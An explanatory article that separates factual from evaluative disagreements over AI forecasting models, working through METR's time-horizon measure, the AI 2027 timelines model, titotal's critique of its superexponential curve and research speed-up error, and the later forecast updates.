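# Separating factual and evaluative disagreements over AI forecasting models

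## What is an AI forecasting model, and what can people dispute in one?

An AI forecasting model is a set of written assumptions, usually a short computer program, that turns estimates about today's AI into a range of dates for some future ability. The two main kinds are timelines models and takeoff models. A timelines model estimates when AI will reach a stated level, such as doing all of a company's programming. A takeoff model starts from such a date and estimates how fast AI will improve once it does much of the AI research. The best-known pair came out with *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month story in which AI overtakes people at every mental task by the end of 2027.

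Arguments over these models mix claims about how the world is or will be with claims about how good a model has to be before anyone should publish it or act on it, and about which mistakes would do the most harm. Telling these claims apart takes some knowledge of what the models contain.

### What a timelines model takes in and puts out

Many recent timelines models start from the time horizon, a measure that METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of mostly software tasks, records how long they take, and gives the same tasks to AI systems. For each AI it then fits a curve that shows how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the AI's 50% time horizon. If *h* is that length and *β* sets how steeply success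 falls away, the chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t* is

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

The 80% horizon is therefore *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*), as METR (2026) sets out in a note on its modelling assumptions. With *β* = 1, an AI that completes 50% of four-hour tasks completes 80% of one-hour tasks. The hours measure how difficult the tasks are, not how long the AI can work alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that AI usually finishes such tasks several times faster than people do.

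The doubling time is the time it takes the horizon to double. From 2019 to 2025 it was about seven months.

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) uses these quantities to forecast the arrival of the "superhuman coder", the milestone on which the AI 2027 story depends. A superhuman coder is an AI system that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, much faster and more cheaply. The full definition specifies that, with 5% of its computing power, the company could run thirty times as many copies as it has research engineers, each working thirty times as fast as the best of them.

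In rough outline, the simpler of their two methods extrapolates from the 80% horizon, which was 15 minutes in March 2025. The forecasters estimated that it was doubling every 4.5 months. Jurkovic guessed that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about 250 working hours. That is a thousand times 15 minutes, or about ten doublings, which at 4.5 months each take until the end of 2028. The forecasters thought growth was about as likely to be superexponential, with each doubling faster than the last, as steady. In the superexponential case, they made each doubling 10% shorter than the one before, so ten doublings take 29 months, until August 2027. Lifland thought the required horizon was about ten years of work, which adds six doublings and moves the two dates to the spring of 2031 and the spring of 2028. The real model also adds time for making the AI cheap and fast, and subtracts time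 because AI speeds up research before then.

However, some doublings are harder for an AI than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

### What a takeoff model adds

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) assumed that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and asked how long the next milestones would take. For each gap between milestones, they guessed how long human researchers would need to cross it alone, with no extra hardware, and how much AI would speed them up. The next milestone is the superhuman researcher, an AI that matches the best human researcher and, like the superhuman coder, works faster and in large numbers. They gave a 15% chance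 that the first superhuman coder would already be such an AI. Otherwise, they guessed that people alone would need about four years. They also guessed that software progress would be 5 times as fast with the superhuman coder and 25 times as fast with the superhuman researcher. With the speed rising from 5 to 25 times during the gap, the four years shrink to about four months. They estimated a median of about a year from the superhuman coder to an AI much better than the best human at every mental task.

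Newer models combine the two halves. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the group behind AI 2027, tracks effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If a new training method reaches the same performance with half the computing power, effective compute doubles even though the number of chips stays the same. The group says that data support only some of the model's inputs and that the rest are "intuitive guesses".

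### Dates as probabilities

Because the inputs are uncertain, forecasters enter most of them as ranges. For the doubling time, Lifland and Jurkovic entered 4.5 months with an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months. In a procedure called Monte Carlo simulation, the program picks a random value for each input from its range, calculates the resulting date, and repeats this thousands of times with new values. The share of runs that land in each year gives a probability distribution over dates. Half the runs fall before the median, and an 80% interval leaves out the earliest and latest tenths. Lifland's version of the simple method gave a median of 2027 and an 80% interval from 2025 to 2039.

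Intervals like this extend much further after the median than before it, because a milestone can arrive decades later than expected but only a few years earlier. In December 2025 Lifland, after adjusting the model's result by hand, gave the full automation of coding a 10% chance of arriving before mid-2027, a 50% chance before mid-2032 and a 90% chance before 2085. The most likely year in such a lopsided distribution usually comes before the median. This has caused confusion about AI 2027, and Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

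A distribution is also harder to refute than a date. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra gave a median of 24 hours for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of less than about 15 hours and the same chance of more than about 40. By early March METR had measured about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, judged the forecast much too conservative. The measurement was still below the 15-to-40-hour range, but it counted against the forecast because ten months of the year remained.

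### Five kinds of premise

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), a study of podcast interviews about AI, sorts the premises of an argument into five kinds: definitions, present facts, forecasts, causal claims and evaluations. In an invented example, Mara forecasts that AI will have automated programming at the leading companies by 2029, and Joel forecasts that it won't.

Mara and Joel may simply mean different things. Perhaps Mara calls programming automated when engineers stop writing code, and Joel only when nobody checks the AI's code either. Then both can be right. Similarly, when the interviewer on AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* asked why the scenario has superhuman AI in 2027, Lifland first had to ask which milestone the question was about. And Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that time horizons estimated from benchmark trends are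 33 times as long as those OpenAI finds in its internal work. That gap is a serious problem for anyone who takes a benchmark horizon to describe office work, but it doesn't make the benchmark figures false, because METR says its tasks are much "cleaner" than real jobs.

Mara and Joel may also disagree about a present fact. Mara believes that engineers at these companies now write a tenth of their code by hand, and Joel believes they write half. Someone could count, but the answer to such a question can depend on how it is measured. METR (2026) reported that when it enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Estimates for a single model are even less certain. METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues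 (2026) warned in the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

A forecast premise is a belief about the future that the main forecast depends on. For example, Mara expects research budgets to double by 2029, and Joel expects investors to lose patience. A causal premise is a belief about cause and effect. Mara thinks training an AI on long tasks makes it better at long tasks in general, while Joel thinks it improves only at tasks like those it trained on.

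Real arguments quickly combine these kinds of claims. In November 2026 METR estimated that AI progress at the company Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate, which is a claim about present fact, and that AI itself had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, which is a causal claim. Starting from those estimates, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027. They also said that a pause or a large slowdown is urgent, which is an evaluation. A reader can accept any one of these claims without accepting the next.

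### Two senses of "evaluative"

Evaluations of a forecasting model come in two sorts, and people who dispute a model often slide between them.

A modelling standard is a judgement about how much evidence, simplicity, testing or disclosure a model needs for a given use. The claim "Eleven data points cannot support this curve" relies on such a standard, and only part of it is statistical. Anyone can drop a point or two, fit the curve again and see how far the forecast date moves. If it moves by four years, that is a fact about the model. Whether four years is too much depends on what the model is for. It may do no harm in a sketch meant to start a discussion but be unacceptable in a model that a government wants to plan by. So two people can agree that the date moves by four years and still disagree about whether the data support the curve.

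The other sort is about which outcomes or errors are worse, as in "missing a real danger is worse than a false alarm". Here a little arithmetic helps. Suppose Mara and Joel both believe that there is a 10% chance of a dangerous AI by 2029, and that Mara thinks missing the danger would be 20 times as bad as a false alarm, while Joel thinks it would be 4 times as bad. If a missed danger is *k* times as bad as a false alarm, a warning is worth giving when the probability of the danger is above 1/(1 + *k*). For Mara the threshold is about 5%, and for Joel it is 20%. She would sound the alarm and he would not, and no further research into the 10% will explain why. (It could still end the quarrel, by moving the probability below 5% or above 20%.)

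### Taking "this is a bad model" apart

People can also dispute whether a program contains a mistake, and these disputes are the easiest to settle. Until 3 March 2026, METR's code wrongly included an extra penalty term when fitting its success curves. METR corrected this and published new figures, and people could accept the correction without changing their views on the future of AI.

A verdict on a whole model can combine all of this. The physicist who writes as titotal called the AI 2027 timelines model "pretty bad". *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) gives several kinds of reasons: a questionable structure, very little testing against data, and a write-up that misdescribed parts of the code. Most people who call a model bad are less explicit. Koçak and colleagues found that speakers left about two in five of their definitions and evaluations unstated, but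 fewer than one in ten of their present facts. The table splits an unexplained verdict on an imaginary timelines model into separate claims.

| What "this is a bad model" may mean | Kind of claim | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The program uses a different doubling time from the one in the write-up. | Computational error | Reading the code and running it again |
| Passing coding tests is not the same as "automating programming". | Definition | Stating both meanings and forecasting each |
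| The best AI's time horizon today is shorter than the model's starting value. | Present fact | Better measurement |
| The supply of chips will level off before 2029. | Forecast | Time; until then, evidence can only shift the odds |
| Faster coding will barely speed up research, because experiments take as long as ever. | Causal claim | Trials that compare research with and without AI |
| Nobody should publish a date that rests on eleven data points. | Evaluation (modelling standard) | Tests of how far the date moves, then agreement on what the model is for |
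| A false alarm would do more harm than a late warning. | Evaluation (outcomes and errors) | Argument or compromise; data on the harms help only in part |

The evidence that could settle the disputes in some of these rows may exist but be unavailable to most people. METR based its estimate for Anthropic on privileged access, and *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Even people who saw that evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways. Outsiders who doubt the estimate have a factual disagreement with METR, but they can't check whether the estimate is right.

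The rows also don't all matter equally to the critic. If the modelers correct the doubling time in the program, the critic may still think the model is bad. A claim is a crux for someone if changing their mind about it would change their mind about the matter in dispute. A factual crux is a claim about how the world is, will be or works, which evidence could in principle settle. An evaluative crux is a claim about what is good, acceptable or worth the risk, including what makes a model acceptable.

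## Which parts of the AI 2027 timelines dispute could be checked?

The AI 2027 timelines model is a good case for separating factual from evaluative disagreements because its code was public and anyone could run it. Lifland and Jurkovic released the model in April 2025. titotal worked through its roughly 300 lines of code in his spare time and published a critique in June. Lifland, who had checked the critique for factual errors before publication, replied the same day. He conceded some mistakes, awarded titotal a $500 bounty and stood by the main conclusions. He also wrote that the criticisms wouldn't significantly move the forecasters' overall median, then edited the reply to say that they plausibly would. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* gave the full answer around December 2025. By then the group had traced a nine-month error to a part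 of the model that Lifland's first reply had barely discussed.

### The two methods

The forecasters used two methods to estimate when a superhuman coder would arrive. In the simpler one, time-horizon extension, they counted doublings from a 15-minute horizon, as described earlier. Lifland gave a 45% chance to steady exponential growth, 45% to superexponential growth, and 10% to growth in which the doublings get slower. He said on AXRP that he gave the first two similar weight because, although he had thought superexponential growth likely, he wasn't sure the data supported it and many people disagreed with him.

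The forecasters preferred their other method, benchmarks and gaps. They first forecast when AI will score 1.5 on RE-Bench, which is their estimate of the best human's score. RE-Bench is a set of machine-learning research tasks from METR. They then do a shorter time-horizon extrapolation and add time for gaps between benchmark tasks and real work, such as the greater complexity of real engineering projects. With their central guesses, the extrapolation adds about 18 months and the gaps another 24.5.

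Anyone can check one of titotal's findings about this method by opening the simulation file, whatever their opinion about AI. The forecasters fitted an S-shaped curve to past RE-Bench scores to estimate when AI would reach a score of 1.5, but the simulation uses a date range that each forecaster typed in instead of that curve. The fitted curve implied early 2026 to early 2027, while Jurkovic entered August 2025 to November 2026 and Lifland entered September 2025 to January 2031.

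Titotal also made a mistake when he wrote that the forecasters had left the typed-in dates out of their write-up, and he called this a falsehood. The dates were in a table in the RE-Bench section. He corrected the passage and apologised, but maintained that readers would still think the curve fed the simulation. The forecasters then added a sentence saying their dates were "informed by but not only derived from" the curve.

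The two sides also argued about the curve's ceiling, which the forecasters had set at 2.0 by judgement. When titotal fitted the ceiling to the scores instead, the fit implied that AI was already close to the highest score it would ever get. Lifland objected that this put the maximum at 0.5, when METR's own reference solutions score 1.0. Both are right. The scores available in 2025 couldn't determine the ceiling, so a forecaster had to guess it or stop using the curve. The forecasters have since dropped RE-Bench from their models.

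### How the curve reaches infinity

Most of the argument was about the superexponential case of time-horizon extension. The write-up gave the 10% rule but no equation, so titotal derived one. Suppose that the first doubling takes a time *T* and that each later doubling takes *d* times as long as the last. Then *n* doublings take

$$T + Td + Td^2 + \dots + Td^{\,n-1} = \frac{T(1-d^n)}{1-d}$$

When *d* is below 1, *dⁿ* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the total never passes *T*/(1 − *d*). The forecasters used *T* = 4.5 months and *d* = 0.9, which gives 45 months. All the doublings there could ever be fit into those 45 months, and the time horizon becomes infinite around the end of 2028. Solving for the horizon *H* after *t* months, with a starting horizon *H*₀, gives

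$$H(t) = H_0\left(1 - \frac{(1-d)\,t}{T}\right)^{\ln 2/\ln d}$$

For *d* = 0.9, the exponent is about −6.6. At 45 months the bracket is zero, so the formula divides by zero. For any later date it returns a complex number, as titotal found when he calculated the horizon for 2030.

The table compares this curve with steady growth, before either model allows for AI speeding up research. A working year is 2,000 hours.

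| Doublings from 15 minutes | 80% time horizon | Time needed if every doubling takes 4.5 months | Time needed if each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 hours | 22.5 months | 18.4 months |
| 10 | 256 hours | 45 months | 29.3 months |
| 20 | About 130 working years | 90 months | 39.5 months |
| 30 | About 130,000 working years | 135 months | 43.1 months |
| No limit | Infinite | Never | 45 months |

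The starting horizon doesn't appear in *T*/(1 − *d*), so changing it doesn't change the date at which the curve becomes infinite. A Reddit user called mambo-12345 replaced the 15-minute starting horizon with 15 nanoseconds, and the program's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035. Getting from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes takes about 36 doublings and 44 of the 45 months, and getting from 15 minutes to infinity takes the remaining month.

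The AI Futures Project accepts the algebra but has a good answer to the nanosecond objection. It thinks the doubling time depends on how capable the AI already is, so an experiment that lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, which delays the whole curve. If the 15-nanosecond AI is 36 doublings behind the real one, its first doubling should take 4.5/0.9³⁶ months, or nearly 17 years, and it reaches an infinite horizon after about 166 years.

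The end date depends entirely on *T* and *d*, and the original model had no uncertainty about *d*. The horizon becomes infinite after 30 months if *d* is 0.85, but after 90 months if it is 0.95. Lifland gave *d* a range in an update that appeared shortly before the critique. He later tried to estimate *d* from his own experience of coding projects, without looking at what his answers would imply. Comparing tasks of hours with tasks of weeks gave him 0.93, and comparing weeks with years gave 0.7. No single value matches both, but the group kept the simple rule, with a median of 0.92, because it found no better function that was equally simple.

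The forecasters withdrew one of their original arguments for the superexponential curve after titotal pointed out that it counted against the curve. They had taken it as a sign of superexponential growth that companies now release models sooner after training them. According to rumour, OpenAI's GPT-4 was released seven months after training, and xAI's Grok 3 after one month. But if a company releases two models a year apart, the first after a seven-month delay and the second after a one-month delay, it finished training them 18 months apart, so the progress between them took longer than the release dates suggest.

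### The error in the research speed-up

The program allows for AI speeding up AI research, whichever growth curve it uses. It treats progress as half software and half computing power, and speeds up only the software half. For example, if software research runs at three times its 2024 pace, overall progress runs at twice its 2024 pace.

Lifland's central estimates were that AI made software research 1.1 times as fast in spring 2025 and would make it 8.5 times as fast once the superhuman coder arrived. The program had to fill in the values between. At the halfway point it used the geometric mean of the two numbers:

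$$\sqrt{1.1 \times 8.5} \approx 3.06$$

Lifland had meant to do this with the extra speed, meaning the part above 1, and then add the 1 back:

$$1 + \sqrt{0.1 \times 7.5} \approx 1.87$$

So at the halfway point the simulated researchers were working over 60% faster than he intended, and the superhuman coder arrived too early.

The forecast alone wouldn't have revealed the problem, because a future speed-up of 3.06 isn't obviously less plausible than one of 1.87. titotal found it with a backcast, which means running a forecasting model backwards to see whether it reproduces the past. With Jurkovic's inputs, the speed-up in 2022 came out at about 0.6, which, taken literally, would mean that AI had been slowing researchers down. Yet Jurkovic estimated in the same write-up that AI tools had made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster between 2022 and 2024. titotal calculated that for the equation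 to give 1.1 in 2025 and 1 in 2022, a superhuman coder would have to speed up research by a factor of only 1.17.

The critic assumed that the forecasters had chosen this equation deliberately, and he called it unjustified. Lifland replied in June that he hadn't had the chance to look deeply into this part of the critique, and that the overall effect of automation seemed reasonable to him. The forecasters later concluded that the program wasn't doing what Lifland had meant. They admit that they can't fully prove what he meant. Their best evidence is that the original code stored each speed-up with 1 already subtracted, which would have been strange if he had wanted the calculation the program actually performed. Whether the equation was a slip or a bad choice, the forecast is wrong, because the equation contradicted the forecasters' own beliefs about the past. A reader could establish that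 without knowing what Lifland intended.

Fixing the error also changed which of the two growth curves better matches METR's older measurements. The faulty version made past research too slow, which lengthened every past doubling. The steady curve's 4.5-month doublings are too fast for the years when seven months was normal, and the error hid this mismatch. The superexponential curve already has longer doublings in the past, so the error lengthened them too much and the curve missed the data badly. In the corrected version, the superexponential curve fits well. The steady curve misses the three earliest points, though it fits the data from 2024 onwards better than it did before the fix.

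titotal's complaint that the superexponential curve doesn't match history was therefore true of the program he had in front of him and is false of the corrected one. The AI Futures Project doesn't claim much credit for the new fit. It says that it was largely lucky, because nobody had run a backcast before publication, and that running one would have exposed the bug.

No measurements of past research speed-ups exist to check the corrected program against. Instead, the group collected six people's guesses about those speed-ups before looking at the new backcast, and found that the backcast roughly matched the guesses. But three of the guesses came from Lifland, Kokotajlo and Jurkovic, and the other three came from trainees working with the group. The agreement shows that the program now matches what its makers believe about the past, but it isn't independent evidence that those beliefs are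 right.

This correction alone moves the median arrival of the superhuman coder nine months later. The group also dealt with the other problems that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had raised, and made a few small improvements of its own. Together, the changes moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. Johnson received $500 too.

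These figures are for time-horizon extension with Lifland's inputs, and his personal forecast had never been that early. His median was 2030 when AI 2027 came out, because he expected factors missing from the models to mostly cause delay. The corrections brought the program's forecast closer to his, and they left intact the claim the group cared most about, that 2027 was a plausible year. Whether a program whose forecast could move by 27 months was fit to publish is an evaluative question.

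### A graph that didn't come from the model

In a side note, the AI 2027 website showed METR's measurements with a curve rising through them towards a superhuman coder in March 2027. titotal couldn't find anything in the code that would produce this curve, and Lifland confirmed that the model hadn't produced it. The curve was a sketch meant to give a rough idea. According to the caption, each doubling gets 15% easier, but the model used 10%. The graph showed Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a time horizon of 30 minutes instead of the correct 15, and it left out the two oldest systems in METR's data, GPT-2 and GPT-3. Scott Alexander, one of the AI 2027 authors, later posted a version that labelled 50% horizons as 80% horizons, and corrected it when titotal told him.

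Months later, the group found that the sketch also had a bug. Its code made each doubling of the *logarithm* of the horizon 15% easier, instead of each doubling of the horizon itself.

This matters more because people used the graph as evidence. When OpenAI's new models landed near the curve in spring 2025, Alexander wrote that the result seemed to support one of the group's predictions. Kokotajlo said that the data were consistent with the superexponential forecast, but that it was "way too early to call". titotal objected that a match with an unrelated curve is no evidence for the model.

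The AI Futures Project apologised for the graph but argues that the mistake made its case look weaker. The sketch was higher in 2025 than a typical model run that reaches a superhuman coder in March 2027, so the new results would have looked like stronger support for early dates if compared with such a run. That is correct, but as the group also says, results like these mostly show how fast the horizon is doubling and provide little evidence about whether the doublings are getting shorter.

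In a related complaint, titotal said the name of the model's "exponential" case was misleading. In that case, the time horizon grows faster than exponentially from one year to the next because AI speeds up the research. The forecasters had meant that growth is exponential before that speed-up, and they added a few words to say so without changing the forecast.

### Two curves through eleven points

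titotal tested whether METR's data could have been used to choose the right curve if the forecasters had made none of these mistakes. He fitted two curves to the 11 measurements available. The first was the forecasters' superexponential curve, with a computer choosing its numbers. The best fit started at a time horizon of 9.5 minutes, with a first doubling of 4.6 months and each later doubling 8.4% shorter than the one before. The second, which he called "quadexp", speeds up more gently and never becomes infinite. Each curve has three adjustable numbers, and he found the difference in fit negligible. Yet by 2030 the superexponential curve gives an infinite time horizon, while quadexp gives a horizon of a few months.

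He then drew six curves, none of which he endorsed, and gave each a story about which data points to trust. Five reach Jurkovic's threshold for a superhuman coder at dates from mid-2026 to 2031, and the sixth levels off below it.

The AI Futures Project agreed with this part of the critique and said it could have appeared on the group's own blog. So by the end of the exchange, the two sides had no factual dispute about what could be inferred from the 11 points. The group bases its case for superexponential growth on an argument about what very capable AI would be like. It has since given that case more weight, which Lifland put at about 90% on AXRP.

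METR had itself fitted three curves to the data up to March 2025, using a straight line, an exponential and a hyperbola, which also reaches infinity in finite time. It reports that the exponential fitted much better than the other two. This counts against the hyperbola but doesn't rule out gentler superexponential curves, such as the two that titotal drew.

### What the newer measurements can tell

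The next measurements came quickly, and at first they could be read as supporting either the old, slow trend or the new, fast one. OpenAI's GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, had an 80% time horizon of 26 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 15 minutes at its release in late February, so counting from then gives a doubling time of about seven months, which fits the slow trend. The AI Futures Project also counted from 1 April, when it published its model, and got about four months, which fits the fast trend. But it used an interval of 3.2 months, and 1 April to 7 August is 4.2 months, which gives a doubling time of 5.3 months.

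Later models made the trend clearer. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time for time horizons at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. The 50% time horizon then jumped from about five hours with Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 hours with Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimates that horizons now grow tenfold each year, compared with about threefold before 2024. Tenfold annual growth means a doubling every 3.6 months.

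Growth has clearly sped up, and forecasters who planned on seven-month doublings were too cautious. There are at least three possible explanations. The doubling time may be getting steadily shorter, as in the superexponential curve. Growth may have switched once, around 2024, to a faster but steady rate. Or the speed-up may be temporary. *METR Time Horizons* gives this third explanation, attributing the fast pace to companies spending more on reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. Companies can't keep raising that spending so quickly once it makes up a sizable share of their computing budgets, and the post predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027.

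These explanations take surprisingly long to produce different numbers. The steady and superexponential curves in the table above both start at 15 minutes in March 2025. By May 2026, the steady curve reaches an 80% horizon of 2.2 hours and the superexponential curve reaches 2.9 hours. Even this gap disappears if the steady doubling time is 4 months instead of 4.5. By December 2026, the original curves reach 6.3 and 15.6 hours, so the superexponential horizon is about two and a half times as long.

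The measurements aren't precise enough to detect this. Cotra gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon, a roughly 12-fold range, and the 80% horizon comes from the same fitted curve. METR has few very long tasks, and for many of these it has only estimates of how long people would take. Its larger set of tasks did narrow the intervals for slightly older models. The interval for Opus 4.5 at first ran past 20 hours, but Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which took its figures from METR's data file in October 2026, lists 2.7 to 10.4 hours.

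METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced the larger task set, already noted that the latest models failed relatively few of the tasks. Within weeks, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the set as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models succeed at almost everything in it. On 8 May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The curves move far apart in that range. According to Metavert, the May update was still the last one logged as of October.

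Testing AIs on longer tasks may not be enough to resolve the dispute, because the result depends so much on which tasks are chosen. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* discusses software tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas. Even for these, it expects the time horizon at 90% reliability to be more like hours or days than months, and to vary greatly with the mix of tasks.

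Lifland described another possible test on AXRP. His case for superexponential growth assumes that AI will acquire general skills for long projects, such as planning and noticing its own mistakes. If so, an AI's success rate should start to fall less steeply as tasks get longer, which means a smaller *β* in METR's formula. A change in *β* could show up before it is clear from the overall trend whether growth is superexponential. Lifland said it didn't seem to have happened yet.

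### How the forecasts have moved since

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the disputed program with the AI Futures Model, which forecast the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model had. The group said this was largely because it had lowered its estimate of how much AI would speed up research before that point. The old model's interpolation error was in its calculation of this speedup, but the new model calculates the speedup differently, and the forecast moved by much more than the nine months attributable to the error.

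The forecasts then moved earlier again, and the new model has a different main milestone, the "automated coder". This is an AI so useful that its company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. This milestone is somewhat easier to reach than the superhuman coder.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | August 2027 (median of time-horizon extension, Lifland's inputs) |
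| The same model after the 2025 corrections | Superhuman coder | November 2029 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median late 2029, Lifland's 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median mid-2028, Lifland's mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027, according to every author |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives the reasons for the April change. METR's new tasks showed a faster trend, and results from new models fit it, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and Lifland cut his to 4.5, the same figure as in the original model. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon that he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. A critic can check the doubling times against METR's data but has no comparable way to check the required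 horizon until an automated coder exists.

By August the group had come to think that time horizons have "huge weaknesses" as a basis for the forecast (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). It's unclear which horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough, and people disagree strongly about the shape of the curve. The group now gives most weight to coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. In the simplest version, the uplift minus 1 grows exponentially, and this is the subtraction that the faulty program had left out. Kokotajlo's central estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months for the part above 1, and an automated coder at an uplift of 20. The part above 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and leads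 to May 2028.

This makes the shape of the curve less important, but the starting value is much harder to measure. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's staff put their own uplift at about 4. METR found only 1.04 to 1.2 in a study, but thinks this is too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The AI Futures Project says the main advantage of time horizons over uplift is that they are easier to measure. It is somewhat reassured that forecasts based on uplift, time horizons and company revenue all gave similar dates. But the same few people chose the inputs for all three, and they acknowledge that they may have unintentionally favoured their existing views.

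Events have so far run behind the original scenario on most measures. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) put measurable progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later at about 75%. But Lifland and colleagues have since calculated that, if METR's November estimate for Anthropic is right, the acceleration due to AI is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Kokotajlo, previously the most bullish of the group, had given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. All of them now expect one in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows progress. Even if they are right, that won't show that the 2025 model used the right curve, because the new forecast relies on METR's estimate of the acceleration and not on the time-horizon trend.

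## Which parts of the AI 2027 dispute turned on what makes a model acceptable?

By the end of the exchange, titotal and the AI Futures Project agreed about most of what the code did and about how little 11 measurements can show. They still disagreed about whether the forecasters should have published the model and whether anyone should act on it. Several of the core disagreements Lifland listed in June 2025 were about modelling standards, such as whether to model things nobody has data on and how much the "least bad" model available is worth. Each standard depends partly on a factual claim, usually unstated, about what makes forecasts accurate or how readers use them.

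### Should people act on a weakly supported model?

titotal writes that people in physics generally want a model to have strong conceptual reasons behind it, or to agree with existing data, before they base decisions on it. He thinks the AI 2027 model meets neither condition. He doesn't object to "shoddy toy models" as an intellectual exercise, but he says he has seen people base life decisions on this one. He would rather they made plans that hold up however AI turns out.

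The AI Futures Project replied that the alternative to modelling is "vibes", or unaided intuition, and that intuition is better with a model than without one. It compared its scenario to war games about an invasion of Taiwan, which are worth running even though nobody can predict how the war would go. Lifland's example is deciding whether to go to law school, which costs a lot at the start and pays off over a career. Someone might put a 10% chance on human-level AI arriving before they graduate and decide to go anyway. Someone who refuses to give a number still has to choose. If they ignore AI as too speculative, they are in effect assuming that human-level AI is far away, and if they avoid all commitments with large upfront costs, they are assuming that it could be close.

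Lifland is right that nobody can avoid choosing, but how accurate the forecast has to be depends on the decision. Suppose, with invented figures, that law school costs $300,000 in fees and lost pay, and that the degree then adds $50,000 a year for 30 years. If AI makes the degree worthless before graduation, the student loses $300,000. Otherwise the student gains $1.2 million. Law school is the better bet unless the chance that AI makes the degree worthless is above 80%. Forecasts of 10% and 50% lead to the same decision, so even a very rough model will do. A very rough model isn't enough for a decision that changes at 40%, because the 2025 corrections cut the model's chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%, which would reverse that decision.

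Arepo, who had checked a draft of the critique, made a similar distinction in the comments under it. Arepo thought it reasonable to use AI 2027 to argue that people shouldn't dismiss the possibility without considering it, but much less defensible to use it to redirect a large share of charitable money.

Another commenter, Ben West, asked which less shoddy models he should base his decisions on, if not this one. Gregory Lewis answered that the critique supported using a wide collection of models, including some in which progress stalls, and giving AI 2027's very little weight. A commenter called JWS argued that a bad model can be worse than none. JWS's examples included the economist Paul Samuelson's prediction that the Soviet economy would overtake the American one, and a paper on government debt that people used to justify austerity in Europe. The paper became much less convincing after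 critics corrected a spreadsheet error. These cases show that a model can give a wrong belief undeserved authority, but not that people would have done better without a model. West replied that intuition is also a way of forecasting and has no special status.

Part of this dispute is the factual question of whether people forecast better after building an explicit model. Titotal suspects they forecast worse, at least for AI, and declined to offer a rival model because he thought precise yearly forecasts would "only cement overconfidence". Lifland says his explicit models seem far superior to his earlier, more intuitive estimates, but that is his opinion of his own work. A fair test would score both sets of forecasts against actual events.

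Lifland and titotal disagree less about robust plans than their tone suggests. Lifland wrote that he basically agreed with the advice, and that people mostly shouldn't do things that would backfire if AI takes a long time. But he objected that nobody can follow the advice without a rough idea of the probabilities. Almost nobody needs to change their plans if "extreme uncertainty" means an equal chance of human-level AI in each of the next 1,000 years, but many people do if it means giving some weight to the short timelines forecast by people who run AI companies. He also pointed out that titotal hadn't said how likely he thought human-level AI was by 2030.

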